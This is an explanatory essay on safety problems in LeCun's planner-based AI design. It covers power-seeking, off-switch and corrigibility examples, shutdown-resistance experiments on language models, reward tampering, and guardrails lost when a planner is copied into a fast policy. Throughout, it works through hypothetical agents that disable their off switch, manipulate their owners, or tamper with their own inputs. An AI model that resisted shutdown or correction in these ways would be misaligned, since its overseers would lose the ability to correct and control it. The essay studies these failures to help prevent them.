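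Russell cited Facebook, which had once maximized clicks and later dropped that objective, as an example of competent people putting a wrong objective into a powerful system. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had noticed the problem and corrected it. The case supports both of them, because experts do write bad objectives and can replace one in a system that doesn't resist.

By the end of the debate, LeCun thought the participants might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed objective, and that people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective nobody can modify. Russell wanted researchers to stop building machines with fixed, known objectives. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing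 Award with LeCun, warned that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. Turner, in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complained that nobody recognized the real question: how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given the environment and what people believe about the agent's objective.

LeCun's 2022 design weakens two arguments he made in 2019. He told Russell that existing AI systems, once trained, carry out tasks "with no regards to the objective" and so can't spontaneously change their behaviour. But the planner in the 2022 design uses its objective whenever it deliberates. He also said that people would be able to modify an AI's intrinsic objective directly, but the 2022 paper makes the intrinsic cost immutable, even to changes from outside.

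### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, according to a magazine article he quoted in the debate. His 2022 paper lists hunger, pain and curiosity among the possible intrinsic costs. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that each of these gives the agent a reason to seek control over its own situation. People might not recharge the agent, so it can lower its expected hunger by sweet-talking them or securing its own electricity. They might also cause it pain, fail to prevent its pain, or give it nothing new to explore.

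Byrnes thinks removing the three terms would not solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the agent well would not be enough either, because an agent with these drives and no kindness would cooperate only while cooperation served those drives.

Whether an incentive for control changes the plan can depend on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose a household robot's owner forgets to charge it one day in ten, and each such day adds 1 to its intrinsic cost. Getting a second charger would add 2 for the effort but save 0.1 a day on average, so it would lower the total only after 20 days. The robot would get the charger if it planned a month ahead, but not if it planned only a week ahead.

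Today's planners look only seconds ahead and have few actions to choose from. A planner that can only move a gripper cannot persuade its owner to hand over a bank card. Their costs cover a single task, so they have nothing more to gain once the scene matches the goal image. LeCun's reply about delivered coffee is right for such systems, but it does not cover an agent with an intrinsic cost, which the agent never finishes minimizing. The 2022 paper describes the agent's ultimate goal as minimizing that cost "over the long run".

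The critic is one of two parts of LeCun's design that would remove the limit on foresight. In the simple version in his paper, it predicts the intrinsic cost at one later moment, so it would estimate that the second charger saves only 0.1. A critic that predicted the total cost over a month would estimate a saving of 3, which is more than the charger's cost of 2. Even a planner that looked only seconds ahead would then have a reason to take a charger within reach. The critic could learn to predict this saving from records of days with and without a spare charger, even if nobody intended it to.

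The agent also plans at several levels. An upper level that plans over weeks could choose "secure a power supply" as a step, which would become the objective for the level below. The lower level would search for ways to achieve this as thoroughly as it would for any other objective, so instrumental goals would probably not be weak drives in such an agent. The guardrails at that level would still apply if they covered the means it found.

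### A guardrail against gaining power

Designers can write guardrails against particular kinds of power. For example, a planner could reject every plan in which the robot holds a bank card or installs software. Such rules are easy to check but narrow, and a more general rule needs a way to measure power.

One candidate is an impact penalty, which makes a plan more expensive the more it changes the world compared with doing nothing. A world model makes the comparison easy, because the planner can simulate the plan and then simulate taking no action:

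penalty = λ ‖s[T] − s_idle[T]‖²

Here s[T] is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan, s_idle[T] is the predicted state if the robot does nothing, and λ is a weight. But this formula measures change, which is a poor guide to power. Painting a wall changes a lot and gives the robot no new abilities, while copying a door key changes almost nothing a camera can see. The formula would also penalize catching a mug as it falls, since the mug breaks if the robot does nothing.

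Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a closer measure in 2020, attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of n auxiliary goals and penalizes any change in how well the agent could achieve them:

penalty = (λ / n) Σ |V_i(after acting) − V_i(after doing nothing)|

V_i is the best result the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i. The copied key now counts toward the penalty, because it would help with any goal that requires opening the locked door. The auxiliary goals needn't be things people value, since gaining power should increase the agent's ability to achieve many unrelated goals. The penalty therefore relies on the second step of the instrumental convergence argument being roughly true.

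Computing the penalty would be slow. LeWM's search considers 9,000 candidate sequences. With 20 auxiliary goals, and one second to plan for each goal from the end of each sequence, a single search would take 50 hours. A network trained to estimate the penalty would be faster, but the planner could exploit its errors, as it could with any learned scoring function.

They would also have to choose λ. If it is too high, the robot won't recharge its battery, because a full battery helps with almost everything. A hard limit on the gain in power from each plan avoids this choice but allows gradual growth. An agent that may increase its power by 1% per plan can multiply it by 2.7 in 100 plans. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner doubted the whole approach of maximizing an objective over outcomes, calling it an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from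 a powerful AI.

A guardrail could instead protect people's power. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) cites Turner's results in support of agents that help others by giving them more choice, which doesn't require knowing what the others want. Turner and colleagues also cite game experiments in which agents became helpful when they maximized a human player's control over the game and adversarial when they minimized it. Under such a guardrail, a plan to shut the child in a bedroom while the robot carries the coffee would score badly, even without a rule against it. But closing a stair gate would also score badly because it takes away some of the child's options, so designers would still have to specify which restrictions are for the child's own good.

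## Shutdown and correction of a planner with a fixed objective

LeCun's safety claim depends on operators being able to repair the robot or switch it off, because any guardrail may turn out to be wrong. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. A corrigible agent tolerates shutdown and alteration, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes. A robot that merely doesn't resist correction meets only part of this standard.

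### Who may change the guardrails

LeCun's 2022 paper says the intrinsic cost must not be subject to learning "(nor to external modifications)". An agent that can't alter its guardrails can't train away a term that restricts it, but if the operators can't alter them either, nobody can fix a mistake in a running agent.

Suppose the designers hard-wire a toddler's reach into the guardrail as 60 centimetres. A year later the child can reach 80 centimetres, and the guardrail accepts plans that put hot coffee 70 centimetres away. If operators are allowed to replace the guardrail term, they change one number, and the planner uses it in its next search. Otherwise, they have to retire the agent and start another with a corrected cost function. This needn't be expensive, since they could copy over the encoder and the world model. But they would first have to shut the old robot down, and a planner's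 objective can favour plans that prevent shutdown.

LeCun wants immutability to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting, but requiring authorisation for changes would also do that, and operators could still make them. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests, lets an agent check the signature on a shutdown request to tell an authorised operator from an impostor. The same check on guardrail updates would let a robot's manufacturer edit its cost functions but stop a burglar from doing so.

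### A switch that takes one step to disable

Suppose a robot gains 1 for every step it works, meaning that its total cost falls by 1. Before each later step, there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off for good. The robot can disable the switch, but this uses up the first step. Over a horizon of T steps, the expected gains are

leave the switch alone: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(T−1) = 20 × (1 − 0.95^T)

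disable the switch: T − 1

| Horizon | Leave it alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 6.03 | 6 |
| 8 steps | 6.73 | 7 |
| 50 steps | 18.5 | 49 |
| 100 steps | 19.9 | 99 |

The planner leaves the switch alone when it plans up to 7 steps ahead and disables it when it plans 8 or more, although its cost function has no term for survival. To prevent this, a guardrail has to add more than 30.5 to the cost of disabling the switch at 50 steps, and more than 79 at 100 steps. Leaving the switch alone never yields more than 20, so at long horizons each extra step raises the necessary penalty by almost 1. A penalty tuned for a 50-step planner would fail if a faster computer let the planner look 100 steps ahead.

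A hard constraint against resisting shutdown needs no weight, but someone has to define what counts as resisting. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley points out that this depends on what people want. A robot that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its owner is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying its owner is not. Thornley uses this to argue that it is hard to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

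The example assumes that a switched-off robot gains nothing, but that depends on how designers write the cost. LeCun's formula adds up the cost of every predicted state up to the horizon, including states after a shutdown. If the robot is switched off with the mug 3 metres from the table and ten steps to go, each of those steps adds 3 to the total, or 30 altogether. If the designers stop counting at shutdown, those steps add nothing, and a robot whose costs are all positive does best by getting someone to switch it off at once.

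In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest giving an AI the goal of being shut down and making useful work the way to reach it. An AI that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks.

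### What the planner leaves out of its forecasts

A world model can learn what a robot's off switch does, because the training data show that commands no longer move the wheels after someone presses it. The planner can therefore compare a future in which the robot works with one in which it stands still. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains why replacing the cost function is different.

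They study an agent in a small grid that should push diamonds into a goal area, but whose reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. Two special tiles let the agent change the function itself. The best course of action depends on how the agent plans:

- An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
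- An agent that judges the future by its present function, and predicts how a corrected function would change its later actions, avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its present function, but plans as if it will choose every later action itself, neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

LeCun's planner works like the agent that ends up gathering diamonds. It scores every predicted state with its current cost function, and its search chooses every action up to the horizon. The simulation never includes a future in which the same robot searches with a different cost function, so preventing such a future doesn't improve a plan's score. For example, a plan doesn't score better for locking the door when the engineer arrives to raise the weight on keeping coffee away from the child.

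This is a real advantage of planning this way, but it has limits. If installing the update means halting the robot for ten minutes, the world model can predict the halt, which gives the planner a reason to avoid it. The planner also has no reason to keep the update channel open, so it might unplug the router to free a socket for the kettle. The result also assumes that the cost function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. LeCun expects AI platforms to be open source, which would let other people read a robot's costs and treat the robot accordingly. The robot could then benefit from changing its costs, for example to convince others that it will cooperate.

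### How a critic can restore the incentive

The critic's records of past states and costs will include some shutdowns and repairs. If the mug usually stayed far from the table for a long time after a hand came near the switch, the critic learns to assign a high cost to a hand near the switch. Even a planner that looks only one step ahead then has a reason to avoid the hand. If deliveries were slower after each visit by the engineer, the critic could learn to assign a high cost to the engineer's van in the drive, even though no part of the agent represents a change of objective.

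Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this problem for agents that learn from rewards. If operators sometimes interrupt such an agent, it may learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the red button used to stop it. They call an agent safely interruptible if it does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions, and they proved that some common learning methods already have this property.

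The difference is what the agent learns from an interruption. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for carrying laundry down the stairs, but a parent stops it at the top half the time, and it then gets 0. A method called Sarsa learns from the action that actually comes next, whoever chose it, so it values reaching the stairs at 5. It would then prefer a worse route worth 7 where the parent can't see it. Another method, Q-learning, learns from the best action available next, so it values reaching the stairs at 10 and keeps using them, even though the parent still stops it half the time. Orseau and Armstrong also showed how to modify Sarsa so that it behaves like Q-learning in this respect.

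LeCun compares his critic's training to A2C, which, like Sarsa, learns from the agent's actual behaviour. But the critic may also learn from states that the planner only simulated, and in those simulations the current cost function controls every action. Engineers could train the critic only on such simulations, or remove the interrupted periods from its records.

They could do the same with the world model. If its training data contained no shutdowns, it would predict uninterrupted work, and the 50-step planner would compare 50 with 49 and leave the switch alone. But the robot would also fail to prepare for a shutdown, so it might be holding a pan over the hob when someone pressed the switch. A world model also trained on a million hours of internet video might still predict what an off switch does.

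### A model of the robot's own future behaviour

A planner that works at several levels builds long plans from steps such as "clean the kitchen every evening", rather than searching over every muscle movement for the next month. Its upper level has to predict what the robot will do when it carries out each step. If the upper model learns this from records of the robot's behaviour, it may learn that the robot behaves differently after an update. The planner then resembles the agent that avoided the user and went on gathering rocks.

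Engineers could try to make the upper model always assume the present cost function. They would have to check that the learned network does this, and they couldn't tell by reading the code. Nobody has tested this in a planner like LeCun's, since hierarchical planning with these models has only just begun.

### Tampering with what the cost receives

An agent can also change the inputs to its cost function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. A household robot could cover its camera with a photograph of a mug on the table.

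Whether a robot benefits from taping a photograph of the goal over its camera depends on what its latent state represents. If the state represents only the current camera image, a planner that minimizes the distance to a goal image can score well by using the photograph. DINO-WM uses a goal image of this kind, though in its block-pushing task the agent is a dot that cannot cover the camera. Everitt and colleagues instead suggest scoring the agent's beliefs about the world, which draw on everything it has seen. A robot that remembers taping up the photograph can still represent the mug as on the counter. LeCun's design includes a memory that could support this.

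The remedy requires the cost function to interpret those beliefs correctly. In one of their examples, one model represents 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9), which would reverse the behaviour that a fixed cost function encourages. This is the same problem as the turned latent space, and it also affects correction. An agent that took the effect into account could gain by resisting updates to its world model, even if nobody changed its guardrails.

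### Compensating the robot for lost steps

Indifference can also come from the cost function. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people who keep a detonator ready in case an AI turns against them. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent by giving it a correction that exactly offsets what it loses:

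score after shutdown = usual shutdown score + (expected score if left on − expected shutdown score)

In the switch example, if the operators turned the robot off after 10 steps, it would get credit for the 40 steps it lost. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 50 and disabling it 49, so the planner would leave the switch alone.

The learned world model and critic would have to estimate the credit accurately. Over 50 steps, the robot's expected loss to shutdown is 31.5 steps. If the estimated credit is below about 97% of that loss, disabling the switch is better again. If pressing the switch also takes one step and the estimate is above about 106%, the robot does best by pressing it immediately. Estimates between those values work, but that range is narrow for a forecast of a robot's future in someone's home.

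Even exact compensation does not make a robot fully corrigible. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for the switch: the AI should want to preserve it, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it. A compensated robot loses nothing if the switch stops working, so it has no reason to preserve or repair it. It could take the switch apart for its battery, or build a second robot without one. In 2015, Soares and colleagues examined several such proposals and found none that met all their requirements, which left the problem "wide-open".

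### A robot that is unsure of its objective

A robot might instead value its off switch because the person pressing it knows something the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already modelled a robot that learns a person's objective. In 2017 they applied the idea to shutdown in a model called the off-switch game, in which the robot can carry out its plan or let a person decide whether to stop it.

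Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the parents and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Disabling the switch and carrying out the plan regardless is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the parents know which case is true, they'll allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so letting them decide is worth 8 on average, which is 4 more.

But the parents may make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability p, letting them decide is worth 8(1 − p) − 4p, which falls below 4 once p exceeds a third. As the robot becomes more confident in the plan, a lower mistake rate is enough to make overriding the parents better. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, a rate of 2% is enough.

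LeCun's planner has no uncertainty about its objective, because its cost function is the objective. Stopping a low-cost plan can only make the result worse as measured by that function.

Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about what a request can do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that carrying on would lead to disaster, so an agent that cares about people will often prefer to stop. LeCun's planner could use some of this evidence. If a parent shouts "Stop!" at a robot, its world model might infer that the child has crawled behind the sofa, and a guardrail about the child would then rule out the robot's route. The shout helps in this case because the parent knows something the robot doesn't. If the parent is objecting to the cost function itself, the shout doesn't help, since no prediction changes that function.

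Thorstad also distinguishes an agent's general preferences from its preferences after someone makes a request. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it on command. LeCun's submission guardrail could work this way by adding a large cost to any state in which someone has told the robot to stop and it hasn't. But a planner can keep that cost low either by obeying the order or by avoiding hearing it. Thorstad's definition of the problem therefore also requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, and the guardrail would need a second cost term to penalize such attempts.

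Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that learns its objective might interrogate people to find out more about their preferences. Such an agent also learns nothing from an instruction that it judges uninformative, and it can judge wrongly if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express their wishes. They suggest a fallback that combines the two approaches, in which the agent learns its objective from people but plans as if nobody will change the learning procedure. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the procedure with a fixed cost function, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

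### Ignoring when shutdown will come

Thornley starts from a weakness that compensation shares with other schemes, which is that a small change can upset an agent's indifference. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, then under ordinary assumptions about preferences, any small improvement to the long life makes the agent prefer it, and the agent might then resist shutdown.

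Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them gets. People can have similar preferences. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random.

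No single score can represent this pattern, because if mint and mint with chocolate chips both score the same as pistachio, they must also score the same as each other. LeCun's cost module outputs a single number for each state, so a planner that only minimizes the total can't have these preferences.

It could still follow the rule that Thornley derives from them for an uncertain world. Let u(X | l) be the expected value of plan X if shutdown comes after l steps. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

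Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sum runs over all the possible shutdown times l. The probabilities of those times don't appear in the formula, so a plan gains nothing by changing them. In the switch example, leaving the switch alone gives l steps of work for every shutdown time, and disabling it gives l − 1. The planner leaves the switch alone at any horizon. (The comparison assumes that disabling the switch leaves at least a tiny chance of shutdown at each time.)

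An explicit planner seems well suited to this rule, because engineers could write it into the scoring step instead of hoping that training produces it. However, the world model would have to forecast what happens after a shutdown at each possible time, and the engineers would have to decide whether a flat battery counts as shutdown. If it does, the rule does not reward the robot for running longer by recharging. LeCun's cost term for a low battery would solve this by penalizing a low battery directly.

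The experiments so far have used training. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins in small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and on run i its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length of life, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, and λ is 0.9. With two lengths, an agent on its ninth run gets 0.81 times the basic reward if it chooses a length it has already chosen six times, and 1.23 times if it chooses one it has chosen only twice. Since the agent can't keep count of its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

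On grids they had not seen before, the agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 means an even chance of each length. Conventionally trained agents scored 0. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for two conventional methods.

The researchers also applied the same kind of reward to language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had affected some of those results, and in October 2026 they published a rerun with four bigger models in an update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In the test closest to the switch example, a model writes a case brief that will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. Spending time on a script that makes a late shutdown more likely lowers those scores to 1 and 7 but raises the average from 5.1 to 5.5. Under Thornley's rule, the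 model should leave the shutdown time alone. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose to write the script.

| Model | Main test: conventional / new training | Small gains only: conventional / new training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

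The training improved every model's answers on a kind of question it hadn't practised. Randomness alone can't explain the improvement, because two models fell below 50% on the small-gains test. But on the main test, all four still paid to influence their shutdown in most of their answers, so the training isn't yet a reliable safeguard. The models also only answered questions about shutdown and never acted under the threat of it.

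Thorstad objects that the proposal reduces performance too much. An agent that could collect a few coins in two steps, or any number of coins by extending its life to five steps, would still choose between the two lifespans at random. Thornley had argued in 2025 that the rule for uncertain situations, meant to govern agents in the wider world, allows them to be useful. The researchers have not yet tested that claim.

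The rule doesn't cover every way of escaping control, either. In a discussion of the update, the researchers acknowledge that an agent would create other agents if doing so helped at every possible shutdown time. They expect people to notice, because the agent would not give up anything to hide it from those who might shut it down.

### Short horizons

The simplest remedy in the switch example is to limit the planner to 7 steps. In 2022, Dalrymple made a related proposal to give the agent an objective that expires, so that it prefers to shut down after some period. Today's planners already look only a few steps ahead.

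The safe planning horizon depends on how likely shutdown is. If the chance of shutdown before each later step is 1%, the planner does better by disabling the switch once its horizon reaches 15 steps, and that threshold falls to 4 steps if the chance is 20%. So the robots that people most often need to stop would need the shortest horizons.

The 5% chance of shutdown is also only an average, and it may rise to 90% before the next step if the owner is already reaching for the switch. A planner that looks 3 steps ahead would then expect 1.2 from leaving the switch alone and 2 from disabling it. A horizon that keeps the robot from disabling the switch on an ordinary day may therefore fail to do so when the owner tries to use it. Putting the switch where the robot can't reach or block it helps more, at least while the robot has few other ways to influence its owner.

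A short horizon also hides slow harms from the planner, and a critic can undo the limit.

### What a repair involves

Engineers can install a corrected guardrail in LeCun's planner without retraining the world model, which predicts outcomes but doesn't score them. To correct a language model, its developers would have to train it further or put a filter around it.

Engineers do need to check or retrain other parts of the agent. The critic has learned to predict the old intrinsic cost. Its memory stores past states as well as their costs, so engineers can compute a new cost for each state and retrain the critic. The configurator may have learned weights that suited the old guardrail. Any reactive policy that learned from the planner's earlier choices keeps following them until someone retrains it.

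Engineers can also test the repair before installing it. They can run the planner from the starting states of a thousand recorded errands, once with the old cost function and once with the new one, and look at every errand where the chosen plan changes. If they have raised the setting for the toddler's reach from 60 to 80 centimetres, the robot should plan to put mugs further from the edge of the table. If it also plans to wait in the hallway until the child has gone to bed, they can correct the new guardrail before any robot uses it.

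## Turning a planner into a fast policy, and what happens to its guardrails

LeCun doesn't expect an agent to plan every movement. He calls deliberate planning "onerous" and wants practice to replace it with a reactive policy. The planner first works out a low-cost sequence of actions ǎ[0], ǎ[1], … for the states s[0], s[1], … Training then adjusts the policy A to reduce

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])),

where D measures how far the policy's action is from the planner's. After enough deliveries, the robot can carry coffee with one pass through the network per action. An agent can have many such policies and run several at once.

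LeCun describes turning a planner into a fast policy as amortized inference. Inference here means searching for good actions, and amortizing it means doing the search during training and reusing the result in every similar situation.

The policy ignores costs, but the cost module still computes the cost of the present state and stores it in memory. A robot that carried hot coffee past the child would therefore record the violation, but nothing in the robot would have acted to prevent it.

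LeCun also suggests using the policy more cautiously, to supply the planner's first guess. The planner then simulates, scores and improves that guess as usual. This shortens the search and keeps every guardrail in force, but the robot still has to plan. The premise that every action passes through the planner therefore still holds, whereas it fails when the policy acts without the planner.

### A small average error

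Training reduces D on average over the recorded states, whereas a guardrail has to hold in every state. Suppose a policy breaks a guardrail in 0.1% of its steps, independently of what happened before. The chance of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is 63% for 1,000 steps and over 99.99% for 10,000. At ten actions a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes.

This calculation has the same form as LeCun's (1 − e)^n argument against language models, and both wrongly assume that errors are independent. If the robot tends to stay too close to the child for 50 steps at a time, the same 0.1% gives about an 18% chance of a violation in 10,000 steps. That is much lower than with independent errors, but still far too high when the harm is a burn. Anyone who finds the argument convincing against language models should also worry about reactive policies.

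D has another fault as a safety measure. If D is an ordinary distance, it treats moving the mug ten centimetres too far towards the child the same as moving it ten centimetres too far away from the child.

### How mistakes compound

The recorded states are ones the planner reached. A bad action can take the policy to a state the planner would never have reached. The policy's training gives it little guidance there, so its next action is more likely to be bad too.

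Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose the policy disagrees with its teacher with probability ε on the teacher's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

J(policy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can spoil. If a step costs 1 when it breaks a guardrail and 0 otherwise, J is the expected number of violations. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy could commit up to 10 more violations than its teacher. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figure would be 0.1.

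In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers run the policy, record the states it reaches, ask the teacher what it would have done in each of them, add the answers to the training data, and train again. If ε is now the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within three steps, u is at most 3, and the policy in the example commits at most 0.3 extra violations. But if the harm lasts for the rest of the run, as it does in the most serious accidents, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is T²ε again.

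A planner is a convenient teacher for this method because developers can query it as many times as they need. The queries have to include states that lead up to an accident, so developers would normally collect them in simulation. Varying the training conditions is no substitute. *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee coverage of the states that a learned policy actually visits.

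### Violations before and after copying

*Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (Samuel and Verma, 2026) has the clearest before-and-after comparison. It simulates a robot arm that alternates motorized joints with segments that stretch under air pressure. The planner has a hard constraint against collisions between neighbouring segments. Each search takes at least 34 milliseconds, but the arm needs a command every 5 milliseconds. A small network can produce a command in 0.18 milliseconds.

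With two segments, the planner never collided. A policy that only imitated it collided in 16% of runs, although its actions were close to the planner's in the states the planner visited. The planner had stayed well away from collisions, so its recordings had no examples of how to back out of one. One round of DAgger cut the rate to 0.6%. After a second round, the arm had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

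The imitation error was a poor guide to how well the policies worked. On the three-segment arm, a wider network raised the share of goals reached from about 64% to 79%, while the error on held-out data barely moved, from 0.0602 to 0.0596. The policy could also be more fragile than the planner it imitated. With a 100-gram load on the same arm, the planner still reached every goal, but the policy reached only 42%.

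In *SD-DPC*, Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026) show how a copy can break a rule that its teacher keeps. The task was to move a point past a circular obstacle. The teacher was itself a neural network, so the experiment tests copying but not planning. The teacher avoided the obstacle in all 500 trials, while a copy with only 12 terms entered it in 60.8% of them. The copy's actions differed from the teacher's by at most 0.08 on the states the teacher visited, but by up to 0.35 on the states the copy reached.

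The teacher also had almost no safety margin, because the lowest-cost route passes close to the obstacle. By the researchers' bound, the margin would have had to be at least 17 times as large to guarantee that the copy was safe. A planner that minimizes a task cost subject to a guardrail will often leave a similarly small margin.

| Simulated task | Teacher | Plain imitation | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
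| Arm, two segments | 0% | 16.0% | 0%, with DAgger |
| Arm, three segments, narrower set of goals | 0.9% | 44.1% | 0.6%, with DAgger and a larger network |
| Arm, three segments, wider set of goals | 0% | 32.8% | 0%, with DAgger and a larger network |
| Point passing an obstacle | 0% | 60.8% | 0.2%, trained on the obstacle penalty |

The figures are the share of runs with a violation. In the last row, Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa kept the same 12 terms but trained them to do the task and avoid the obstacle, instead of matching the teacher's actions. LeCun's design could be trained the same way, because all its modules are differentiable. Training would run the policy through the world model and adjust the policy to lower the predicted cost, which includes the guardrails. The policy would then learn which errors are dangerous, but nothing would check its actions after training.

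Imitation also fails when the planner has two equally good answers. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, simulated a robot that moves at constant speed and has to steer round an obstacle. From directly in front, left and right are equally good. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average of the two, which is to drive straight on. (Kim and colleagues' parking planner had the same trouble with a pillar.)

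In 500 runs of 100 steps each, the imitating policy was inside the obstacle at 861 steps. A policy trained on an estimate of the planner's total cost, including its penalty for entering the obstacle, was inside it at 108 steps. Some runs may have started too close to the obstacle to avoid it. Samuel and Verma prevented a similar conflict by making their planner always choose the same posture for the same goal.

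### The wrong rule, and the old rule

A policy can match the planner perfectly in training and still have learned a different rule. Suppose the child is playing on the rug in every training home. The planner steers round the child and therefore round the rug, so a policy that only avoids rugs makes no errors. In a home where the child is sitting by the sofa, that policy still carries the coffee smoothly, but without steering round the child. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The system stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

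The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent learned from rewards, not by copying a planner, so the result applies to copied planners only by analogy. But the cause would be the same, since in each case the training data fits both the intended rule and an unintended one.

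DAgger doesn't help with the rug, because the policy keeps running in the same homes, where its actions already match the planner's. Developers have to vary the child's position in training, and they can only introduce variations they think of. Unlike the policy, the planner would apply its guardrail to the child by the sofa without new training, provided the encoder had kept the child's position.

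The policy can also inherit the planner's mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on imagined experience can retain biases from that experience even if it no longer uses the world model. If the planner has found plans that exploit the model's errors, the policy may learn those plans, and correcting the model afterwards won't remove them.

Correcting a guardrail also doesn't change a policy that has finished training. If engineers correct the setting for the toddler's reach, they have to find every policy that handles a mug, rerun the planner to get new answers, and retrain those policies.

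Samuel and Verma started with 331,000 recorded steps for the two-segment arm. At 16 seconds per action, V-JEPA 2-AC's planner would need 61 days to relabel that many steps on one machine, and a planner that took one second would need about four days. In the meantime, the robot could go back to slowly planning its deliveries. LeCun's design lets people change a guardrail without retraining, but only for the actions that the agent still plans.

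### Proofs for small systems

Control engineers have long used neural networks to approximate slow planners, and some of their methods preserve a guarantee. The trick is to design a planner that can tolerate its own copy's errors. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, did this in four steps:

1. Choose an error η, and design a planner that would still satisfy every constraint if each of its actions were off by up to η.
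2. Train a network on the planner's actions.
3. Run the network from random starting states, and count the runs in which its error never exceeds η.
4. Use a statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, to turn that count into a guarantee.

If a share m of p test runs pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

m − √( ln(2/δ) / (2p) ).

They tried the method on a simulated chemical reactor whose state is a temperature and a concentration. The network learned from 1.6 million examples and passed 99.87% of 34,980 test runs. With δ = 0.01, the formula subtracts 0.87 percentage points, so the reactor stays within its limits in at least 99% of runs, with 99% confidence. The network ran over 200 times faster than the planner, though the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes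 later methods that use the same inequality.

A household robot needs a much stronger guarantee. Even with a tighter formula than Hoeffding's, it would take about 3.3 million test errands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the robot injures someone on at most 1.4 errands in a million. The test errands would also have to resemble the ones in real homes.

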